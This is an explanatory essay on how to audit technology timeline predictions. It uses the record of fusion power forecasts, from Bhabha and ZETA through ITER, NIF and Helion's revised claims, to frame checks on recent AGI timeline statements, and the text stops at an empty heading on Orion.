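# Auditing technology timeline claims: what fusion power's record teaches about AGI predictions

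## What makes a timeline claim checkable?

A timeline claim is a public statement that a technology will reach a stated point by or around a stated time. In February 1968, the magazine Science News reported that David J. Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thought full-scale development of power from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could begin within five years. He thought it might take another 20 to 30 years for fusion to reach the power grid. Temming reprinted the passage half a century later in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, when no fusion plant was supplying electricity. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). AGI roughly means AI that does most valuable intellectual work at least as well as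 people.

Governments and investors commit money on the basis of claims like these, but few people check later whether the claims came true. Fusion has the longest record of such dates, so it is a natural place to learn how to check the ones about AGI. Rose's date has passed and Hassabis's has not, but both raise the same practical problem of what someone would have to write down when the claim is made so that people can later agree on whether it came true.

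### The parts of a claim

An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a claim later, wants to know the event, the date, the probability, any conditions, who made the claim, and to whom. Neither claim includes all of these.

| | Rose, February 1968 | Hassabis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Full-scale development begins; later, fusion moves into the power grid | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
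| Date | Development by early 1973; the grid 20 to 30 years after that | Roughly October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Probability | None, only "could" and "might" | None reported |
| Conditions | None in the reprinted passage | None reported |
| Speaker | A researcher in the field | The head of a company building the technology |
| Audience | Readers of a popular science magazine | Readers of a newspaper profile |

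Rose's date has to be calculated. If development had taken the full five years to get going, fusion would have reached the grid between 1993 and 2003. If it had started at once, the window would have opened in 1988. The heading over the item, "Power within 30 years", implied a deadline of 1998 and left out both the "could" and the "might". Anyone who remembered only the heading would have remembered a bolder claim than Rose's, with a deadline five years before his latest date.

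The missing probability is a bigger problem. Something that "might" take 20 to 30 years might also take 60, and the sentence fits almost any degree of confidence. Some claims made after the 1960s have the same problem. Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* collects printed versions of the old joke about fusion, including a 2015 news item on an MIT reactor design that might become real "in as little as a decade". Nothing that happened or failed to happen before 2025 could have contradicted that. Hassabis made a somewhat better claim in April 2026, when he called AGI within five years very likely, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). His claim attaches a degree of confidence to a deadline, although one listener will take "very likely" to mean 70% and another 95%.

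Who makes a claim strongly affects how much weight it deserves beforehand, though not whether the event happens. Hassabis can see systems that outsiders cannot, but he also runs a company that gains if people believe AGI is near. The audience matters too, because speakers adjust what they say to suit their listeners. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer windows from Hassabis earlier in 2026, at Davos and at a summit in India, and therefore describes exactly how his predicted dates have changed as disputed.

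A forecast given in years also can't be checked without the date it was made. Kanchwala mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave two to three years as well, for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Amodei said this in January 2025, so his range ends in January 2028, before Hassabis's begins.

### Forecasts, targets and conditional claims

A forecast is what the speaker expects, while a target is what the speaker is aiming for. A person can sensibly aim for a date while privately doubting it. Temming's 2018 update has one of each, a sentence apart. The target was to switch on ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, in 2025. The forecast, which Temming attributed to optimists, was that the first fusion power plants would be on the grid no sooner than 2040. Only an earlier arrival could refute that forecast, so it would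 be consistent with a world that still had no fusion plants in 2100.

ITER was scheduled to switch on in 2025 and did not, but an auditor can't infer from this what anyone at ITER believed in 2018. Managers set tight schedules partly to keep staff and suppliers moving, and a team that hit every target would probably be setting them too loosely. An auditor who treats targets as forecasts will therefore conclude that a field is full of bad forecasters. Treating forecasts as targets is also a mistake, because it excuses bad forecasters. A founder can attract attention by announcing a machine by 2030, then say in 2030 that the date was always an aspiration. An auditor can avoid both mistakes only by establishing whether a claim is a target or a forecast when the speaker makes it, if necessary by asking.

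A conditional claim states what the speaker expects if something else happens. Suppose a physicist says that a laboratory could prove a reactor design within five years, provided the money is there. If the money never comes, the claim is void, and the auditor should count it as neither a hit nor a miss. Such conditions do fail. For example, congressional budget cuts ended the work of TFTR, the big American fusion experiment of the 1980s and 1990s (Nuclear News, 2002). But a speaker who never named a sum can always excuse a missed prediction by saying the funding fell short, so a condition needs a figure to be usable.

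AGI forecasts also depend on conditions, which are often unstated. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about theirs. They largely assume that investment and technical progress continue, and they list what might stop them, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. An auditor could use that list, but it would need thresholds, such as how tight credit must get before the forecast no longer applies.

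Mixing the kinds of claim also makes comparisons over time unreliable. If the date a company gave in 2020 was a target and the date it gave in 2025 was a forecast, the two may differ mostly because the company switched from stating a hope to stating an expectation, rather than because of a delay.

### The events: fusion power and AGI

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, into heavier ones and converts a little of their mass into energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures. At those temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid wall could hold. Magnetic confinement holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields, most often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Laser fusion, the best-known form of inertial confinement, crushes a small pellet of fuel so fast that some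 of it fuses before the pellet flies apart. In most power plant designs, the heat would then drive a steam turbine, as in a coal plant.

A claim about "fusion" may refer to any of several different achievements between a working experiment and a working industry. The earliest is scientific breakeven, the point where the scientific gain, Q, passes 1. Q is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. Nuclear News reported in 2002 that three large tokamaks had reached conditions close to breakeven, TFTR in the United States, JET in England and JT-60 in Japan.

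Net electricity is much harder, because Q ignores what the rest of the machine consumes. Take some invented round numbers. A machine puts 100 units of heat into its plasma, using heating equipment that turns 40% of its electricity into useful heat, so it draws 250 units from the grid. At Q = 1 the plasma gives back its 100 units plus another 100 from fusion. A turbine that converts 40% of that heat yields 80 units of electricity. The operators have reached scientific breakeven and lost 170 units. To come out even they need

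0.4 × 100 × (1 + Q) = 250,

which gives Q = 5.25, and that is before anyone has paid for the magnets, pumps and cooling. Temming describes ITER as the first magnetic reactor meant to put out more energy than it consumes. That is right for the energy going into and out of the plasma. ITER has no turbine and will generate no electricity at all.

The next milestone after net electricity is a demonstration plant, which has to deliver power to a grid for long periods without failing. The last is a commercial plant, which has to sell electricity at a price people will pay when they have alternatives. This step has little to do with plasma physics. The physicist Robert Park, whom Popik quotes, warned in 2000 that capital costs might keep fusion impractical until most other energy sources had run out. Rose's phrase about fusion moving into the power grid could refer to either plant.

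AGI has no such ladder, or at least no agreed one. A study by Sarma and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models under human direction, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. It also distinguishes between when a capability first exists inside a company, when it is widely used, and when it visibly affects the economy. Predicted dates vary widely depending on which concept or stage is chosen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

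The people building the systems also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. On September 3, 2026, about seven weeks before reports of Hassabis's new date appeared, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" than a contractual trigger. Siegler himself thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Australian specialists disputed the announcement in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026). These disagreements don't show that Hassabis or Brockman is wrong, but nobody can confirm either man's claim until someone specifies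 which definition of AGI it uses.

### Horizon and slip rate

The horizon of a claim is the number of years between the day a person makes it and the date it names. When the same person, or the same field, names a new date later, the slip rate measures how far the date has moved per calendar year:

slip rate = (new date − old date) ÷ (years between the two claims).

A slip rate of 0 means the predicted date hasn't changed. A rate of 1 means the date moves one year later for every year that passes, so the time remaining never shrinks. A negative rate means the date has moved earlier.

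Popik's collection includes an exchange from a British internet newsgroup in 2006. One poster repeated the line that fusion is always 40 years away, and another objected that it had been 40 years away 30 years ago and was now only 25. Taken literally, the predicted date moved from 2016 to 2031 between 1976 and 2006, slipping 15 years in 30, a rate of 0.5. If that rate held, the wait would shrink by half a year every year, and fusion would arrive 50 years later, in 2056. At a rate of 1, the wait would never shrink and fusion would never arrive. The second poster was joking, so these figures are not evidence about fusion, but they show why the rate of slippage matters.

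Hassabis's dates have moved earlier instead. According to 澎湃新闻, he gave three to five years in June 2026, with an error of no more than a year, and two to three in October. Using the middle of each range, his date moved from June 2030 to April 2029, which is 14 months closer in four months, or a slip rate of −3.5. The near ends of the two ranges give −2 and the far ends −5. This spread suggests that slip rates calculated over a few months from round numbers in interviews are unreliable. The 14-month shift is also barely larger than the margin of error Hassabis gave in June. The figures do support the direction of the shift, which he confirms: "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

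### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with the exact words of a claim and when and where it was made. Rose's case shows how quickly these details get lost. The heading had already changed the claim, and Temming's reprint has an ellipsis between the five years and the 20 to 30, so a careful auditor would want the 1968 issue itself. Hassabis gave his date in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, but most people who repeat it got it from a summary.

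The next step is to archive the source, because pages change. Fried's report on Astra, for example, carried a notice when it was published that the story was still developing. A dated copy settles later disputes about what the page contained on that date.

Then the auditor writes the resolution criterion, the test that decides whether the claim came true, with a source for the answer and a deadline. For Rose's claim it might read, "By the end of February 2003, official energy statistics show at least one fusion plant delivering electricity to a public grid." Ideally someone writes the criterion before the outcome is known and gets the speaker to accept it. That is impossible for a claim from 1968, and hindsight can bias the criterion, so it is reasonable to score both a generous reading and a strict one. Rose's claim fails whether "move into the power grid" means one plant or a whole industry,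 so its vagueness doesn't change the result. Vagueness could change the result for an AGI claim, because on Brockman's reading the event may already have happened.

Until its deadline passes, a timeline claim is censored, meaning nobody can fully score it yet. The auditor can wait, or can check milestones, which are intermediate results that should appear along the way. Rose's forecast included one, full-scale development by early 1973, decades before grid power. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes several-week software projects on its own. But a milestone helps predict the final date only if the steps after it are reasonably well understood. Fusion researchers came close to scientific breakeven in the 1990s, inside Rose's window, and grid power did not follow.

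The next step is to score the claim. If the speaker gave a probability, it can be scored with a formula that rewards honest probabilities. Rose gave none, so we can measure only the gap between his date and the event. Fusion still hadn't arrived at the end of 2026, almost 24 years after the latest date he gave, so the final error can only be larger than that.

A score means little until the auditor compares it with a baseline, the score a simple rule would have earned on the same question. Someone who predicted every year since 1968 that no fusion plant would reach the grid in the following year would have been right more than fifty times in a row without knowing any plasma physics. The same rule applied to AGI would also be right every year until it failed. Rose's estimate did worse than the rule, but he was attempting something harder, because the rule could never have helped anyone decide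 when to start building power lines.

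## What dates were set for public fusion programmes, and what happened?

Rose was one scientist talking to a magazine. Governments and public laboratories have also set dates for fusion, and their dates have mattered more because they control budgets. The record begins at a United Nations conference thirteen years before Rose's estimate.

### Bhabha's two decades

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were keeping their fusion research secret, but Bhabha was not bound by their rules. He predicted that within two decades scientists would have a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2008), reprinted the passage in a booklet on the history of fusion. Bhabha gave thin support for his prediction, arguing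 that no known science ruled out controlled fusion and that less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi ran the first fission reactor.

Bhabha's literal words predicted a method rather than a power station. TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) gives a stronger version, in which people would have controlled the reaction and turned it into useful electric power by 1975. TIME's reporter may have heard Bhabha say more outside the hall, where he insisted that he was being conservative. Another IAEA text slightly misquotes the prediction and argues that it was "in some sense" true, because within twenty years researchers had confined plasma in tokamaks at more than ten million degrees and detected neutrons from it.

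That reading is too generous, because Bhabha went on to say that the discovery would solve the world's energy problem forever, and a machine that consumes far more energy than it releases can't do that. On the reading that best fits his speech, the prediction had failed by August 1975. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and knew about the secret American experiments, was more cautious that week and called fusion power a long-range project.

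### ZETA

Britain's ZETA, a doughnut-shaped aluminium chamber at the Harwell laboratory, started up in 1957. It heated deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, by driving a huge electric current through it. On 30 August it began producing large numbers of neutrons, which deuterium nuclei can release when they fuse. A power station needs thermonuclear fusion, in which the heat of the whole plasma drives the reactions, and the neutrons alone did not prove that ZETA had achieved it. Electric fields can also make a few nuclei fuse by accelerating them into others, but that process always uses more energy than it yields.

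British officials were careful at first. In November 1957 a minister told the House of Commons that the neutrons "probably" came from thermonuclear reactions but might have another source (Hansard, 1957). Sir John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, was similarly guarded when he opened a press conference at Harwell in January 1958. The 400 journalists wanted a yes or a no, and he eventually said he was "90 percent certain", according to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018). In Pease (2008), *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*, Alan Gibson, who worked on ZETA, called this an honest estimate but said that "the journalists took it as gospel". The journalists had some excuse, because the *Nature* editorial that accompanied the results, which Austin quotes, congratulated the scientists on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction".

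Less than four months later Harwell announced that the neutrons came from instabilities in the plasma and were not thermonuclear. Being wrong once at 90% confidence doesn't show that Cockcroft was overconfident, since one such statement in ten should turn out wrong. But there were reasons for doubt at the time. Lyman Spitzer, who had started American fusion research, wrote in a note published alongside the results that the reported numbers contradicted theory and that some unknown mechanism seemed to be at work.

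Cockcroft also gave a date for fusion power, but it was vaguer than the one people remember. In TIME's *Toward H-Power*, he said that it could not possibly take less than ten years and might take as long as 50, and that "Twenty plus is about the most reasonable guess." Most newspapers reported this as 20 years, according to Pease. Hansard's *Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions* records that a week after the press conference R. A. Butler, answering for the Prime Minister, told the Commons that Cockcroft had perhaps erred "on the side of modesty" in the number of years he named, suggesting that even 20 years was too cautious.

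The digitised text of Gritten's *Britain takes first step to H-power*, printed in the Pacific Tribune on 31 January 1958, gives Cockcroft's estimate as "99 years plus", but the scan is poor and the number was almost certainly 20. Gritten also recorded Cockcroft's most confident forecast, which hardly anyone repeats. Cockcroft said he had no doubt that within a year a modified ZETA would far surpass the temperature at the centre of the sun, about 15 million degrees. ZETA never reached that temperature, and this was the first of his forecasts to fail.

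Harwell's correction addressed the neutrons but did not change the date. On 19 May the Prime Minister told Parliament that there had been "no recent reassessment" of the prospects for thermonuclear power, according to Hansard (1958). In September, at the second Geneva conference, Cockcroft endorsed the timetable of Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA team. Thonemann thought that breakeven might well take ten years, and that it would probably take at least another ten to find out whether an economic fusion power station was practicable. The "twenty plus" years forecast in January for achieving fusion power had become the time needed just to find out whether it was practicable. Someone calculating a slip rate from the numbers would find almost no slip, because the numbers don't reflect this change in what was being forecast.

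Both versions failed. No machine reached scientific breakeven by 1968, or for more than fifty years afterwards. Even Cockcroft's long estimate of 50 years expired in 2008.

### The 1976 plan

American fusion researchers were spending about $30 million a year in 1971. One of them conceded in *Fusion* (Post 1971) that optimism had led the field into "premature rejoicing" before, and expected believers and sceptics to keep arguing about the timetable until somebody had a working plant. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, funding grew. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported that fusion programmes received nearly one and a half times as much money in fiscal years 1974 to 1979 as in the previous 23 years combined. It attributed the increase partly to a general belief that fusion would help solve the country's energy problems.

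The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the agency in charge, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* in 1976. Its planners described five funding paths, which they called Logics, and said when a demonstration reactor might operate on each, rather than committing to one date. The acknowledgements include a D. Rose of MIT, presumably the man who had talked to Science News eight years earlier.

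| Path | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost to that point, 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Possibly never | No total given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
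| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

ERDA's plan is one of the best conditional claims in fusion's history because it gave year-by-year budgets for its paths, so anyone can check whether the money came. Surprisingly, going faster was expected to cost slightly less in total, up to a point, because most of the money was for running the laboratories, and a programme that finished sooner would run them for fewer years. Only the crash programme, Logic V, was expected to cost much more.

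A widely shared online chart redraws these funding curves and labels the lowest one "fusion never". The planners were less definite, writing that at the pace of Logic I a practical system "might never be built" and, elsewhere, that this path would put the demonstration reactor "far out in time". They were describing a programme with no deadline and did not identify a level of spending below which fusion was impossible.

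The chart also leaves out the physics, though the planners listed physics and engineering results, alongside funding, among the things that would set the pace. In the reference case for Logic III, the tokamak was to move from a test reactor in 1981 to a larger prototype in 1985, a machine making net electricity in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. On the same funding path, good results would move the demonstration reactor to 1995 and disappointing ones to 2005. If a review in 1979 rated both the physics and the engineering poor, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no demonstration date for that case.

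### Was fusion "not funded" rather than wrong?

People who defend fusion's record often point to this plan, arguing that the scientists said what they needed and Congress never paid. They are right that Congress never paid. The budget for magnetic fusion peaked in 1984 at roughly $470 million, or about $300 million in 1978 dollars, when Logic II required $413 million and Logic III about $650 million. By 1997 the budget had fallen to around $230 million, perhaps $100 million in 1978 dollars, when Logic II required $582 million. Even at its peak, the programme received less than half of what the 1998 date assumed.

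The condition was not met, so the 1998 date is void under the rule for conditional claims. The defence is right on this point, and an auditor would be wrong to list the date among fusion's broken promises.

But the plan's defenders usually go further and claim that the money would have produced a reactor. The plan is not evidence of that, because nobody ran Logic III, IV or V, and their dates came from planners' assumptions, including the assumption that adequate progress would be evident along the way. At the opposite extreme, the physicist Michael Dittmar concluded in *The Future of Nuclear Energy* that commercial fusion power will never become a reality. He and the plan's keenest defender would both have expected no demonstration reactor by 1998 on the money actually spent, so the absence of one gives no reason to prefer either view.

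The steps that did get money offer a partial test of the schedule. Congress funded TFTR, the test reactor planned for 1981, which produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half late but respectable for a machine of its kind. However, TFTR did not run on its intended fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, until December 1993, by which time Logic III would have had a later machine producing net electricity. At its best, TFTR released roughly a quarter of the power used to heat the plasma. Tight budgets after 1984 explain some of the wait, so the comparison is imperfect, but the power shortfall suggests that the physics was also harder than the planners had hoped.

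Another machine supports the defence. The plan included a large "mirror" experiment, which traps plasma in a straight magnetic bottle with strong fields at both ends. The Livermore laboratory in California finished a bigger version in 1986 for more than $300 million, but the government closed it for lack of money before it had run a single experiment, so nobody found out whether it would work.

The defence has another weakness. Paul Thomas, who worked on the European tokamak JET and had hoped in 1988 that the next machines would reach ignition, told Windridge (2018) that people had underestimated both the scale of the endeavour and "the difficulty of obtaining funding". If that difficulty is predictable, a forecast of when fusion will arrive ought to include it. ERDA's planners acknowledged that others would decide the funding, but they put no probability on any of the five paths. A utility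 deciding in 1976 whether to build coal plants needed to know how likely Congress was to pay for fusion, as well as when it might arrive if Congress did.

### The 1980 Act

Congress then adopted much of the timetable, but not the funding. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on 7 October 1980, set a goal of operating an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The target for the demonstration plant had moved back about two years in the little over four years since Logic III, a slip rate of roughly 0.5 years per year.

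A US law like this sets goals and authorises spending, but Congress still decides each year how much money the programme gets. President Reagan took office three months after the Act became law and declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the Act's provisions, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The United States had not built the engineering device by 1990 or the plant by 2000.

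Congress set these dates as targets and also controlled the money needed to meet them. The misses are therefore weak evidence of what physicists expected and better evidence about Congress.

### ITER

ITER grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Its seven members are now China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Its schedules give two main dates, one for first plasma, when the machine is switched on, and one for the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, when it should begin producing substantial amounts of fusion power. The slip rates below use whole calendar years because the dates don't support finer precision.

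| Schedule set in | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation | Slip rate, first plasma | Slip rate, deuterium-tritium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About 2020 | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole period | | | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In both 2006 and 2024, the official schedule put first plasma ten years away, so the date slipped by 18 years in 18 years. This fits the old joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away, but one project can't show whether that is true of the whole field. Answering that requires statistical studies of many forecasts.

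The 2034 date is not quite comparable with the earlier ones, so the nine-year shift overstates the latest delay. Under the 2016 schedule, first plasma meant a brief, low-power test of an incomplete machine, after which engineers would spend years installing the rest. The 2024 schedule dropped that test and starts research in 2034 with a more complete machine. ITER's managers prefer to compare the dates for running the magnets at full energy, which moved from 2033 to 2036. The date for deuterium-tritium operation, which moved by four years, is a fairer measure because it refers to much the same event in every schedule. Its slip rate has fallen with each revision, but three intervals are too few to establish a trend.

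The ITER Organization blamed the 2024 revision on the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, and defects in components already on site. Sections of the vacuum vessel had edges too uneven to weld together properly, and corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. The organization estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

ITER's members commission regular independent reviews of its management. In 2013 the review team, led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommended replacing the director-general sooner than planned, cutting the number of senior managers and drawing up a realistic schedule. A new director-general arrived in 2015, and the members approved new dates in 2016, so for about three years ITER had an official timetable that its own reviewers did not consider realistic.

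Windridge, a consultant to a private fusion company, blames long delays at both ITER and the American laser project on political will and funding that fell short of the field's ambitions. Those shortfalls may explain why ITER took two decades to get from an idea to an agreement. They are a weaker explanation for the delays after 2006, when the members had committed to building the machine and its target date still slipped a year for every year that passed.

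### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Livermore, fires 192 laser beams at a target holding a peppercorn-sized fuel pellet. The government built it for about $3.5 billion, mainly to study the physics of nuclear weapons without testing them. It began operating in 2009 with a campaign to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Ignition is the point at which fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to sustain themselves.

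The deadline passed without ignition. Lack of money doesn't explain this well, because the laboratory had a working laser. The implosions were less symmetrical and less stable than the computer models had predicted, and the fuel did not get hot and dense enough. NIF is the closest example in the public record of a path with its funding largely in place, and it still missed its date. This shows that funding a fusion experiment doesn't guarantee its timetable, though it doesn't show what would have happened on Logic III, which concerned magnetic machines.

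After NIF missed its target date, officials became less optimistic. In 2016 the agency that funds NIF wrote that the question was whether, not when, the facility could reach ignition in its existing configuration. In October 2018, Windridge reported that NIF's latest energy output was less than a thirtieth of what ignition required. Someone extrapolating from that progress could reasonably have concluded that NIF would never succeed.

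On 5 December 2022, a little over ten years after the deadline, a shot delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to the target and released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5. The delay is shorter under a physicist's definition of ignition, in which the fuel heats itself faster than it loses energy. A shot in August 2021 met that definition but released less energy than the laser delivered. The laboratory waited to announce success until a shot met the stricter test it had been using, which required more fusion energy out than laser energy in. The success shows that a missed date, even one followed by years of poor results, is weak evidence that the event will never happen. The doubters of 2016 may still have been right about the original configuration, because the researchers kept improving the targets and the laser.

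It is equally weak evidence that a power plant is close. NIF's lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. A turbine converting 40% of the 3.15 megajoules into electricity would have recovered about 1.3 megajoules, less than half a percent of what the shot consumed. By April 2025 the yield had risen to 8.6 megajoules, enough for the same turbine to recover a little over 1%. NIF's lasers use old technology, and more efficient ones would help a great deal, but a power plant would also have to fire several times a second, all day, with a cheap new target each time.

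A fusion plant would also have to make its own tritium fuel, which barely exists in nature, by letting neutrons from the reaction strike lithium. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, calculate that a plant supplying a gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, and that every neutron would have to produce about 1.05 new tritium nuclei to cover losses. They argue that making tritium and capturing the neutrons' energy are together arguably harder than scaling today's experiments up to commercial size. They promote rival reactions that release few neutrons, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. But nobody has yet run a fusion machine on tritium that it made for itself, and NIF's results don't show how long that will take, because its researchers have never had to make their own.

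## How do private fusion companies set and change their dates?

Public fusion programmes record their dates in official plans and parliamentary answers, and outside reviewers check some of those dates. Private companies announce theirs in press releases, in interviews and on their websites, which they can rewrite at any time. The Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, counts more than 50 such companies, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

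Helion, based in Everett, Washington, deserves the closest look because it promises electricity years sooner than its competitors do and has signed a contract to supply it. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and investors valued it at $15.5 billion in 2026. That September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company had been softening its claims.

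### How Helion plans to make electricity

Helion forms a ring of plasma at each end of a long machine and fires the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour. Magnets squeeze the merged plasma until some of it fuses. The plasma then expands and pushes back on the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils without a steam turbine. The company claims it can recover electricity this way at more than 95% efficiency, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

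If that is right, the usual order of milestones doesn't apply to Helion. The steam-turbine machine in the earlier example needed a Q of 5.25 to produce net electricity. Suppose instead that a machine puts 100 units of electricity into its plasma without loss and recovers 95% of the energy the plasma then holds. It comes out even when

0.95 × 100 × (1 + Q) = 100,

which gives a Q of about 0.05. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* contains the same argument, that efficient recovery allows net electricity while Q is still below 1.

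The required Q depends strongly on the recovery efficiency and the fuel. At 85% recovery, roughly what Helion's models suggest for a plasma, it rises to about 0.18. With deuterium and tritium, neutrons carry off about four-fifths of the fusion energy, which the coils can't recover, so the required Q at 85% is about 0.88. Helion eventually wants to burn deuterium with helium-3, which releases most of its energy in charged particles but needs higher temperatures.

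Outsiders can't check how efficiently Helion's machine recovers energy. In a May 2025 copy of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Helion wrote that it had recovered over 95% of the energy in tests without plasma, but had not released results for tests with plasma.

### Four ways to revise a claim

A company can change a timeline claim in four ways, and Helion has used all of them. It can move the date and keep the event the same, which a slip rate measures. It can weaken the event, which a slip rate doesn't measure, just as it didn't measure the change in what Cockcroft's 20 years referred to in 1958. It can replace a clear term with one it doesn't define, so that nobody can tell whether the new claim is weaker. It can also delete the text, so that an auditor without a saved copy has nothing to compare.

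| Subject | Earlier claim | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net energy gain | By 2017 (said in 2014) | By 2018 (said in 2015), then by 2021 (reported in 2018) | Date moved |
| Polaris, the seventh prototype | Net electricity as soon as 2024 (said in 2021) | "Demonstrating electricity from fusion", with no date | Event weakened, date dropped |
| Orion, the first power plant | Producing electricity by 2028 | "Begin initial operations in 2028" | Term left undefined, old text removed |
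| Orion at 50 megawatts | 2029, after a start in 2028 | 2029 or 2030 | Date moved by up to a year |

### Net energy gain within three years

In 2014 David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal that "if our physics holds" the company hoped to reach net energy gain in the next three years. This quotation comes from SNS's *HELION* (2025), a newsletter that took it from a Reddit user's list of old Helion claims, so a careful auditor would check it against the newspaper. Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program* paraphrases Kirtley more boldly, reporting that he said in 2014 that Helion could have a reactor running in three years. The paraphrase omits the condition, but the condition was close to useless anyway, since almost any technical failure could count as the physics not holding.

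In 2015 Kirtley again predicted three years, this time for "scientific net energy gain", according to Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028*. In October 2018 the website Next Big Future reported that Helion planned to break even in less than three years. The date had moved from 2017 to about 2021 in four years, a slip rate of roughly 1. The Reddit list also includes predictions of profitable fusion energy and a 50-megawatt pilot plant in 2019, but those are Next Big Future's words, so it would be unfair to score Kirtley on them without knowing what he told the site.

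When MIT Technology Review asked Helion in 2023 whether it had ever reached net gain, a representative declined to answer, citing competition, but said the early timelines had assumed the company would raise money faster than it did. That may well be true, but the condition Kirtley stated in 2014 concerned physics, and Helion added the one about money after the dates had passed. The American planners of 1976, by contrast, published their budgets in advance. Helion's explanation also doesn't apply to the 2024 date for Polaris, which the company announced in 2021 along with a $500 million funding round.

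### Polaris and the missing word

Helion had hoped Polaris would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, the year it started operating. In January 2026 Polaris fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees Celsius, both firsts for a privately developed machine, according to Helion (2026). Scientific American found in spring 2026 that no published results confirmed net power from Polaris.

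By then Helion had stopped promising net power. Neuhauser presents this change alongside others that Helion made in 2026, but saved copies show that it happened earlier. In about early 2023, the Reddit user copied a sentence from Helion's website predicting "a small amount of net electricity" from Polaris. In the May 2025 copy of the website, Polaris's goal was to create "a small amount of electricity". The deadline fell between those dates, but the copies don't show whether Helion removed the word "net" before or after it knew it would miss the deadline.

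Helion has given two explanations. In the May 2026 version of its *Frequently asked questions*, the company wrote that people draw the boundary for "net" in different places, so the term "created more confusion than clarity". On its page about Polaris, as reproduced in coralcarbon's hostile blog post *Helion*, the company wrote that the term "didn't align with the commercial-driven goals" of the prototype and wasn't as clear as intended. Helion could have addressed the confusion by defining the term. Only the remark about goals comes close to acknowledging that the company now has a different aim.

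The complaint about confusion has some merit. Proxima Fusion, a German competitor, warns in *Talking about Q greater than 1* that people often misunderstand "net energy", and it avoids phrases such as "more energy than it consumes" unless it means the whole plant. But "net electricity" is much clearer than "net energy", and Helion's explainer on ignition uses a measure of it from a paper by the physicists Sam Wurzel and Scott Hsu. Helion could have kept the goal and stated where it would measure net electricity.

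Helion does describe how it will test the new goal. Engineers will measure the energy stored in the capacitors before and after a pulse, and will have to show that some of the returned energy came from fusion. Polaris can store 50 megajoules for each pulse. In a hypothetical example, if a pulse used all 50 and returned 45, of which 0.1 came from fusion, Polaris would pass the new test but fall 5 megajoules short of the old one. Passing would still matter, because Helion's whole design depends on recovering electricity directly from a fusion plasma in this way, which nobody has done. But it would not show whether the machine can ever produce more energy than it uses.

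### Orion and the Microsoft contract

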